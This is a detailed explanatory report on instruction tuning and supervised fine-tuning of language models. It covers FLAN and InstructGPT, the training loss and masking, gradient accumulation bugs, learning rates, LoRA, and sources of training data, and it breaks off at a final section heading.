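# Instruction tuning of large language models: how supervised fine-tuning works, where it fails, and what its critics have shown

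## What is instruction tuning, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Instruction tuning trains a large language model to carry out requests. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text, collect many written instructions with a good response to each, and train the model to produce those responses. The method dates from 2021, and developers now use some form of it on nearly all chat assistants. Researchers still disagree about whether it adds ability or only changes how the model answers, and about what it damages in the process.

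### A model that continues text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other writing. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

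That procedure doesn't involve a user. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows the effect by comparing the base model GPT-3 with a tuned version called InstructGPT. The prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began "People went to the moon, and they took". GPT-3's output is a sound continuation, since a line like that prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises, where the next line is usually another exercise, but it doesn't give the explanation the prompt asked for.

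Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely doing the task a user has in mind. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" for this reason and argued that making a model bigger does not by itself fix the problem.

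Users of base models had a workaround, which was to put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt so that the most likely continuation was a solution to the next one. This is called few-shot prompting; zero-shot prompting leaves the examples out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested a Google base model of 137 billion parameters on translation from English to French. It scored 11.2 with no examples and 31.5 with five on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The model could translate fairly well, but only if the user knew to include examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning was meant to remove that requirement.

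### The basic terms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to predict given target responses token by token, with essentially the same loss as pretraining. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of instructions and responses. Many responses in current datasets contain a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates a complete response, called a rollout. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores the rollout, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model therefore trains on its own responses, whereas in SFT it trains on text that somebody else has chosen. Researchers call a model under training a "policy", so its own responses are on-policy data, and responses from any other source, including most SFT data, are off-policy data.

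Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form the teacher writes answers to a set of instructions and the student goes through SFT on them. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, also give a more exact version, in which training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

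KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, such as every token that could come next. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens a probability of 0.5 each before tuning, and 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the tuned model from the original is about 0.37. The divergence of the original from the tuned model is about 0.51, so the order matters.

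Han and colleagues put the teacher first in the divergence, which penalises a student most for giving little probability to things the teacher often writes. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, put the student first and compute the divergence on the student's own rollouts, which penalises a student for writing things the teacher would rarely write. This arrangement is called on-policy distillation.

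### From language tasks to chat models

Wei and colleagues built their instructions from 62 existing public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering, which they sorted into twelve clusters by type of task. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as a plain request. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. They called the tuned model FLAN. To test it on one type of task, they trained a separate copy without any datasets from that cluster, so that good results on translation, for example, could not come from tuning on other translation data.

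FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that had done best for each dataset on separate development data. On English-to-French translation, it averaged 32.9 with no examples in the prompt, slightly more than the base model scored with five.

The gains had limits. On seven tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its base model on only three, as one would expect of a method meant to help a text-continuing model handle requests. The gains also depended on the instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and outputs with no instruction, or with only the name of the dataset, results on new tasks were substantially worse. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, tuning lowered performance on the held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues guessed that the forty or so training tasks had used up a small model's capacity.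 But small size alone does not prevent tuning from working, since the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did well six months later with different data and an added RL stage.

Other groups were doing similar work. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. Its training data came from a collection that combined 170 English datasets with 2,052 prompt templates, according to the survey *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Natural Instructions, also from 2021, covered 61 tasks and took its instructions from the guidelines given to human annotators. Its successor covered 1,616 tasks.

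All of these were collections of tasks that researchers already knew how to score. Ouyang and colleagues looked instead at what OpenAI's customers typed. In their sample, 45.6% of prompts were requests for open-ended text generation and another 11.2% were for brainstorming. Classification and answering questions from a supplied passage, which are standard tasks in academic datasets, together made up about 6%.

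The researchers' solution was a three-stage procedure that used a team of 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers used SFT to train GPT-3 on the resulting examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the tuned model responded to about 31,000 more prompts, and an RL algorithm called PPO trained it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

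Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results reflect all three stages of InstructGPT's training, not SFT alone. Against a version of GPT-3 trained only with SFT, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, while versions tuned on the T0 and FLAN data won 26.8% and 29.8%. So training on the contractors' demonstrations served users better than training on the public task collections, and preference-based training improved the results considerably further. Most of the judges came from the group that had supplied the training data, but a separate set of contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

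This still required hired workers and a model that outsiders could not download. In early 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA base models to researchers, and in March a Stanford group published Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on responses written by an OpenAI model. Similar chat models followed within weeks. University labs could now make such models cheaply, and much of the criticism of instruction tuning began with closer study of them.

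### Where SFT sits today

Post-training is everything that happens to a model after pretraining, and SFT is now one of several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence unusually fully for a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining comes first, then mid-training on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data, then an extension to longer documents. SFT, preference training and RL follow. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with roughly 47 days for base training and nine for post-training. SFT took about two of those nine days, including trial runs at four learning rates.

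Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter open model that Liu and colleagues trained on AMD hardware, follows the same order.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected science, mathematics and reasoning text | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then more mathematics and code | about 214 billion tokens |
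| SFT | Instructions with responses, including reasoning | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 150,000 pairs |
| RL | Prompts whose requirements a program can check | 29,800 prompts |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own rollouts, compared with two teachers | generated during training |

Training stages overlap more than a table suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into mid-training, and Liu and colleagues' pretraining mix contains SFT-style data. Recent "base models" have therefore often already trained on many instructions, so comparing such a model before and after SFT understates the total effect of instruction data.

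The order of SFT and RL also varies. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a 375-billion-parameter model for which SFT came last. The team first used RL to train five specialist versions, for search, tool use and other tasks, and merged their weights into one model. It then tested the merged model and ran SFT on 330 billion tokens to address the weaknesses it found, mostly using data from two other companies' models. SFT took 8.6 days and RL took 4.7. Two of the team's mid-sized models had SFT and no RL, and the smallest had RL and no SFT. Ettinger and colleagues also released research variants that go straight from the base model to RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses one formulation for both fixed and model-generated data, so developers can vary the mixture and its timing without a separate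 algorithm for each stage.

Still, the purpose of the SFT stage has barely changed since 2021. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that further pretraining made Evon, a model for Indian languages, fluent but not a helpful assistant. Its developers used SFT to teach it to follow requests, call tools, keep up a conversation and reply in the right language and script.

### The name, and the case against the method

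Researchers define "instruction tuning" differently. The survey by Zhang and colleagues (2023, last revised December 2024) uses it interchangeably with "supervised fine-tuning" (SFT) unless otherwise specified. *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning*, a conference tutorial by Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2025), also uses it for preference training and reinforcement learning (RL). This broader usage makes criticisms harder to weigh, because most of them concern imitation of given answers, and RL is the remedy usually proposed. In this report, "SFT" means the method, "instruction tuning" means its use on instruction–response pairs, and preference training and RL keep their own names.

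The survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists the main criticisms of instruction tuning. One is that good instructions are hard to write, and existing datasets are limited in quantity, variety and creativity. Another is that SFT improves a model only on tasks that the training data covers heavily. The survey's main evidence for this is a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, who tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The tuned models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but did not improve on tasks outside the data.

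The broadest criticism is that models learn surface patterns, such as the format of an answer, rather than the task. In 2023, Kung and Peng removed everything from task definitions except information about the output, and in another test supplied examples with wrong answers. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the originals. This seems to conflict with FLAN, where removing the instructions hurt performance substantially, but Wei and colleagues' harshest version removed everything, while Kung and Peng kept the output information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from SFT are often superficial, but neither experiment alone supports so strong a claim.

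Later work has reported more problems. Han and colleagues cite studies in which instruction tuning degraded a model's knowledge or introduced security weaknesses. The dispute over whether SFT makes models memorise examples while RL teaches them something more general intensified in 2025, after the survey's last revision.

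## How does supervised fine-tuning change a model, step by step?

SFT repeats a short procedure thousands of times. A program gives the model a prompt and a reference answer, computes the probability the model assigns to that answer, and adjusts the weights to raise it. SFT differs from pretraining mainly in how developers format the text and which tokens they train the model to predict.

### One example, from text to update

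*SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used open-source training program, uses the example question "What color is the sky?" with the answer "It is blue." Shortening the answer to "Blue." makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

The program first uses a chat template to turn the exchange into a single string, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. A base model may have seen these markers rarely or never, so SFT has to teach it that an answer follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and that the end marker follows the answer. When people later use the model, the software wraps their messages in the same template and stops generating once the end marker appears. Hugging Face therefore tells developers to match the model's end-of-sequence token to the template, since otherwise the model may not stop properly.

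Next, the program splits the string into tokens. The response "Blue." becomes three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end marker. The program then labels each position with the token that comes next. If that next token belongs to the prompt, the program replaces the label with −100, which makes the loss function skip that position. This is called masking. The model still processes the prompt as context, but it is not trained to write prompts.

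In the forward pass, the model processes the whole sequence at once and computes its next-token probabilities at every position. The loss uses only the probability of the reference token at each response position:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the response token at step t, y_<t stands for the response tokens before it, and θ stands for the weights. The sum runs over the response tokens. Suppose the model gives the three tokens these probabilities:

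| Response token | Probability | Loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Full stop | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| End marker | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The total is about 2.41, the negative natural logarithm of the whole answer's probability (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09). Training programs usually report the mean per token, which is 0.803 here. Both values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

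The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change as that weight changed. At the output, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step pushes the reference token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. The full stop therefore gets an upward push of 0.8, "Blue" gets 0.5 and the end marker gets 0.1. Tokens that the model already predicts well have little influence on the update.

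Finally, an optimiser moves the weights a small step against the gradient g:

θ_new = θ − η · g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. In practice, each update combines a batch of many examples.

### Assumptions built into the loss

The loss treats the reference answer as the only right one. If the reference is "Blue.", the update lowers the score of "It" at the first position, even though "It is blue." answers the question equally well. A large dataset reduces this problem because similar questions come with differently worded answers. RL avoids it when a checker can accept any correct answer. Some researchers have rewritten SFT as an RL update (a policy gradient) to analyse the difference.

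The loss also gives every response token the same weight. It penalizes a wrong digit in a calculation no more than an unexpected conjunction, although the wrong digit may make the answer wrong. The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues against this uniform weighting.

The third assumption is that everything written so far is correct. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it, not from its own output. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *Controllable AI* (2026) attributes its popularity to stable gradients and to the ability to train on all positions in parallel, since the whole answer is available from the start. However, the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

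If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong token at each step, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers would contain at least one error. The harm then depends on whether the model can recover. The position paper on token priority cites theoretical work in which the bound on total error grows faster than the length of the text, and it describes models that carry on from a flawed context into "total logical collapse". That bound describes the worst case, and experiments suggest milder effects. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in quality when a model of audio tokens generates from its own earlier output, but it cites evidence that such errors may matter little for text.

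One older remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces reference tokens with the model's own predictions during training. RL and on-policy distillation train on complete responses that the model generates.

### Whether to train on the prompt

Masking the prompt is a convention, and it doesn't suit every dataset. For *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on seven small datasets, computing the loss either over the response alone or over the prompt as well, except for the template's markers. They compared the results on 18 standard language tasks and on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

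On 9,229 examples from the Dolly dataset, training on the prompt raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 21.5% to 30.8%. On a set of 13,533 examples with long instructions and short answers, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, it stayed at about 33%.

Two properties of the data explained much of the variation in how much training on the prompt helped. It helped more when instructions were long compared with answers. A scientific dataset whose instructions were about 25 times as long as its answers gained more than a general one whose instructions were half as long as its answers. The benefit also grew as the number of examples fell, when Shi and colleagues held the ratio of lengths at about ten. They attribute both effects to overfitting, meaning that the model fits its training examples too closely. A short answer contains few tokens to learn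 from, and the prompt adds more. Consistent with this explanation, models trained on the prompt had a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data, and their outputs resembled the training answers less. Shi and colleagues suggest training on the prompt for particular datasets, not as a new standard.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights from 0 to 1 in the training loss. They trained 525 models, covering 35 combinations of weights for each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The usual setting, a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, never had the best average score. A weight of 1 on both was best in one of the 15 pairings. The best combination beat the usual setting by 6.55% on average.

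That average probably overstates what a developer would gain. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the best of 35 settings with a single fixed one, so chance alone would produce some improvement. Nine of the gains were below 5% and six were above 10%, and the best weights varied with the model, the data and the benchmark. Surprisingly, training on prompts alone, with no weight on the responses, often improved instruction following over the base model.

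### How to average over answers of different lengths

Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. If the program adds up all the token losses and divides by 1,010, the long answer gets 99% of the weight. If it first averages within each answer and then across the two, each answer gets half the weight, and a token in the short answer counts a hundred times as much as one in the long answer. Neither method is wrong, but in a dataset that mixes brief replies with long chains of thought, per-token averaging gives the brief replies little influence.

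In 2024, common libraries were found to have been switching partway from one method to the other without their users being told. The cause was gradient accumulation, which saves memory. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of a GPU that can hold only eight examples at a time. The program processes four such mini-batches, adds up their gradients, and only then updates the weights, as if it had used a batch of 32. The result should match that of the full batch, but it didn't, because the libraries computed a per-token average within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, even when one mini-batch contained far more response tokens than another.

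If the two answers above are in separate mini-batches, with mean losses of 2.0 for the short one and 0.5 for the long one, the correct per-token average is (20 + 500) / 1,010, or about 0.51, but averaging the two means gives 1.25. When each mini-batch contains a single example, this error turns per-token averaging into per-example averaging. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by muellerzr, a member of the team behind Hugging Face's Transformers library, explains that the equivalence fails because the texts differ in length.

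According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a researcher had noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, traced it to the denominator used to average the loss. A day later, Hugging Face announced a correction in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) that divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in all the accumulated mini-batches.

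Unsloth also argues that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, but its proof assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length, which is rarely true. If the long answer in the example had the mean loss of 2.0 and the short one 0.5, the faulty figure would be too low. Unsloth showed that the error changed the trained weights slightly, and that the change grew with the number of accumulation steps, but it did not test whether the models' answers got worse. Small differences between pre-fix SFT runs that used different accumulation settings therefore deserve some caution.

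Developers can sometimes skip gradient accumulation. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* studies batches as small as one example, proposes a way to adjust the optimiser for them, and calls accumulation wasteful.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate is usually the most important setting a developer chooses. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Google's Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems and changed only the learning rate. Accuracy was 6.9% at a rate of 0.000011, 20.5% at 0.00063 and 1.5% at 0.0036. If the rate is too low, the model is still undertrained after the same number of steps, and if it is too high, each step overshoots until training breaks down. These runs used LoRA, which needs higher rates than training all the weights.

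The most systematic measurements come from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure, and used four datasets from its customers. Across nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the best learning rate for training all the weights was close to 0.00003. Unusually, a model had revised every training answer until it passed the same evaluation later used to score the results, so the data is cleaner than most and the evaluation is not independent of it.

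Researchers disagree about how the best learning rate depends on batch size. Lee and colleagues found that it rose roughly in proportion to batch size, while O'Neill and colleagues found that it hardly changed. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) tunes the learning rate separately for each batch size and still finds that batch size has a critical effect on results. Anyone comparing two training methods therefore has to tune both learning rate and batch size for each method.

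### How many times to repeat the data

An epoch is one pass through the training data. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss, the loss on held-out examples, reached its minimum at about two epochs and then rose in every setting they ran. Replacing repeated examples with new ones lowered validation loss in all 30 comparisons. They advise collecting more data and stopping at about two epochs.

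Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for long chains of thought. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how many different examples the model saw. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averaged 17% on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples. They had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, so the comparison if anything favoured the larger dataset.

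Much of the difference came from the model learning to finish its responses within the 30,000-token limit. Only 24% of responses finished after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response has no final answer to score. Gains levelled off once the model predicted almost every training token correctly. Training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on reasoning that ended in a right one. Too much repetition could also lower performance. A 4-billion-parameter model scored highest after eight epochs, at 29%, and fell to 12% after 128.

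The two studies' findings conflict less than their recommendations. In both, validation loss rose with repetition while task scores held steady or improved. Validation loss is therefore a poor guide to the number of epochs, although O'Neill and colleagues found it reliable for choosing learning rate and batch size for a given model and dataset. O'Neill's team recommends stopping early mainly because of side effects. In one of their worst cases, the model followed simple, checkable instructions on 73% of prompts after two epochs but 34% after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues saw no more forgetting from repetition than from a single pass through the larger dataset.

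### Packing and noise

Examples differ in length, but a GPU processes them in rectangular blocks, so programs fill the gaps with padding tokens and mask them. Packing reduces the computation wasted on padding by placing several examples end to end in one sequence. The program then has to stop the model from using one example as context for the next, because they are adjacent only by chance. Packing also changes how many examples go into each update, which matters for the learning rate and for averaging.

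NEFTune adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, during training only. The noise should make it harder for the model to memorise exact wording. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, NEFTune raised the AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate on six of the seven datasets, by as much as ten points, and lowered it by 2.6 points on LIMA. Averages on the standard language tasks moved by less than a point either way, and results on two other tests of open-ended answers were mixed. The evidence for NEFTune therefore depends heavily on one benchmark judged by a model.

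### LoRA: training a small correction

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the optimiser has to store several extra numbers for each. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published by an AI company in September 2025, this usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

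W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

W is one of the model's weight matrices. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million values. With a rank r of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 values, about 0.4% as many as W. The product B · A has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W as a correction, but it can express only a limited set of changes. The constant α scales the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction starts at zero and training begins from the original model.

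After training, developers can add the correction to W, so the model runs as fast as it did before. They can also keep the correction separate and serve many tuned versions from one copy of the base weights. LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning because it does not compute gradients for W.

A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that full fine-tuning makes changes whose rank is 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA, so it is not obvious that LoRA's smaller correction should be enough. Thinking Machines tested when LoRA's limit on rank matters, using Llama and Qwen models, ranks from 1 to 512, and a separately tuned learning rate for each setting. LoRA matched the loss of full fine-tuning under two conditions.

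The first is that LoRA covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights. Early users applied it only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. This worked less well, even with the same number of trained values.

The second condition is that the LoRA has enough capacity for the data. Low-rank runs followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million values. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per value, so this LoRA could hold about 6 million bits. Text typically carries about 1 bit of loss per token, so the LoRA could in principle memorise about 6,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Most SFT datasets for a single task fit within a moderate rank, but the largest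 general ones may not. Thinking Machines also found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank doesn't fix this.

Later work mostly supports these findings but gives full fine-tuning a slight advantage in validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues made 72 matched comparisons of full fine-tuning and LoRA, and full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss every time. LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap narrowed as models grew. On the customers' own evaluations, LoRA did as well or better. Raising LoRA's rank lowered the loss up to a rank of about 64, after which the loss levelled off.

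LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, about ten times higher according to Thinking Machines and about 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues. Comparisons that overlook this can mislead. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to detect unsafe prompts, using learning rates fixed in advance. LoRA scored 82.57% and full fine-tuning 84.63%, a gap of 2.06 percentage points. A later search on validation data showed that the fixed rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The gap may therefore come from the choice of rates.

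The same problem affects the many proposed improvements to LoRA. Lee and colleagues examined 64 studies and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants on a small Qwen model, the best results were all within 0.84 points of each other. On their larger models, where they tested four of the variants, no gap exceeded two points at rank 128. When they varied the rank on Gemma-3-1B, the widest gap was 2.15 points. The original paper on PiSSA, one of the variants, reported a gain of around 10%, but PiSSA works best at a learning rate about ten times lower than plain LoRA's, so testing both at the same rate can easily favour one of them.

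### What changes inside the model

The loss shows how a model's predictions change but not what happens inside it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, before and after training. Chopra fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools, and examined layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

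Compared directly, the activations before and after fine-tuning were almost the same. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, stayed at 0.96 or above for every task and layer. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or kind of text. Measured on these features, similarity fell much further, to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on logical inference (his introduction gives 0.509). Early layers changed less and in a simpler way. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for at least 68% of the variation in the change for every task, compared with at most 33% at layer 22.

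Some of the affected features had no obvious connection to the training task. Features related to computer code made up four of the ten that switched on or off at layer 22 after training on logical inference, and five of the twenty after training on school mathematics. Chopra concludes that SFT disturbs parts of the model that it does not need to change, but these counts are very small.

His other main claim, that safety training acts mostly on early layers, is weaker. He bases it on finding 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Mathematics and tool calling showed the reverse pattern. But the method collects the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts show only that three directions crossed a statistical threshold at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the late layer more than the early one,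 as the other tasks did.

The drop in feature similarity is also hard to interpret without a control. Features switch on at a threshold, so even a small random disturbance would change some of them, and Chopra doesn't report how many would change this way. The study covers one small model, with 2,000 training examples for three of the tasks and 50 for tool calling. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how further SFT changes an assistant, but not how a base model changes when it first becomes an assistant.

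## Where do the training examples come from, and which ones help?

Two developers who fine-tune the same base model with the same settings can end up with very different assistants if they train on different examples. Developers get instruction–response pairs in four main ways. They can convert existing datasets with templates, ask people to write new pairs, have a stronger model write them, or keep the best pairs written by the model they are training. Recent training sets usually mix pairs from several of these sources.

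### Templates over existing datasets

Language researchers had built hundreds of labelled datasets before anyone trained a chat assistant. A dataset for testing inference, for example, labels each pair of sentences with a number: 0 if the first sentence implies the second, 1 if it leaves the matter open, and 2 if the two contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues give a template that turns such a pair into a question: "If Premise is true, is it also true that Hypothesis?" A program inserts the two sentences, say "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is making music", and replaces the label 0 with the answer "yes". Researchers used templates like this to build the Flan collection, P3 (which was used to train T0), and xP3, the multilingual successor to P3.

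Super-Natural Instructions, the 1,616-task successor to Natural Instructions, gives the model fuller guidance by providing a definition for each task, along with correct and incorrect examples and an explanation of each. In one task, the model reads a few lines of a negotiation between campers and decides whether the last speaker is making small talk to build rapport. When a camper says they love being outdoors with their son, the target answer is "Yes". The collection contains about 5 million such items in 55 languages.

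Making training examples from templates takes little work because the answers already exist, but most of those answers are a word or a phrase, and the tasks are narrow. Templates also copy errors in the source data. In one P3 example, the model must decide whether "he like Mary" implies "he like Mary's cat".

### Examples written by people

Dolly, a dataset from the software company Databricks, contains 15,000 examples of seven types. For a brainstorming example, a writer might type "Give me some ideas to manage my manager" and then answer it. Summaries and questions about a passage use text from Wikipedia.

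OpenAssistant collected whole conversations as trees. Contributors wrote opening prompts, which others rated, and the organisers used the good ones as roots. Contributors then added replies, playing either the user or the assistant, and others scored the replies and ranked the assistant replies. Any path from the root to a later message is a conversation that a model can train on. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings.

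That ratio gives some idea of the cost of checking human work. Without checks, quality depends on each writer's knowledge and effort. LIMA tried to solve this by using only 1,000 examples, chosen very carefully.

### Examples written by a stronger model

Self-Instruct, published in late 2022, replaced most of the human writing with text generated by GPT-3. The process starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. A program shows GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, and GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions. GPT-3 then writes an answer to each new instruction, along with an input if the instruction needs one. After seeing a task about planning breakfast, it might write a request for a week of packed lunches and then a menu. The program discards instructions worded too much like earlier ones, adds the rest to the pool, and repeats the process. This produced about 82,000 examples.

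Self-Instruct's filter checks only whether an instruction is new, so wrong answers get through. The first experiment trained GPT-3 on its own output, so Han and colleagues class the method as self-improvement. Alpaca's developers turned it into distillation by generating 52,002 examples in a similar loop with a later OpenAI model that already followed instructions.

Evol-Instruct, the method used to generate training data for the WizardLM models, is designed to produce harder examples. A model rewrites an existing instruction to add a constraint or another step of reasoning, or writes a new instruction on a rarer topic. "List three breakfast foods" might become a request for a week of nut-free breakfasts on a fixed budget. The model then answers the new instruction, and a filter removes failed rewrites.

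A student model trained this way copies its teacher's mistakes and style along with its good answers, and researchers dispute how much of the teacher's ability it gains. To keep Olmo 3 from copying unwanted traits, Ettinger and colleagues filtered its training data to remove answers that mentioned other developers or their models' cut-off dates, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

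### Examples written by the model under training

Instruction back-translation generates instructions for text that already exists on the web, which contains many good explanations. Developers first train a model on a small set of human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the response. Given a web page about pruning roses, it might generate "How should I prune my roses?" A second model, tuned on the same pairs in the usual direction, grades the resulting pairs. Developers train on the pairs with the best grades and then use the improved model to grade again. The answers keep the variety of human writing, but nobody wrote them as replies, and the grading model may overrate incorrect answers on subjects its training covered poorly.

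In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and a check determines which to keep. This works best when a program can do the checking, for instance by running code. Ettinger and colleagues used answers from a teacher model instead of the model being trained. For each programming prompt, they generated up to 16 answers with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

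Rejection sampling tends to reduce variety. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10%. Sixteen attempts at each will yield an average of 14.4 correct answers to the easy problem and 1.6 to the hard one, so the training set will contain nine times as many solutions to the easy problem, which the model needs to practise less. Developers can limit the number of answers they keep per prompt, but a problem the model never solves will still be missing from the training set.

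### No single dataset is best

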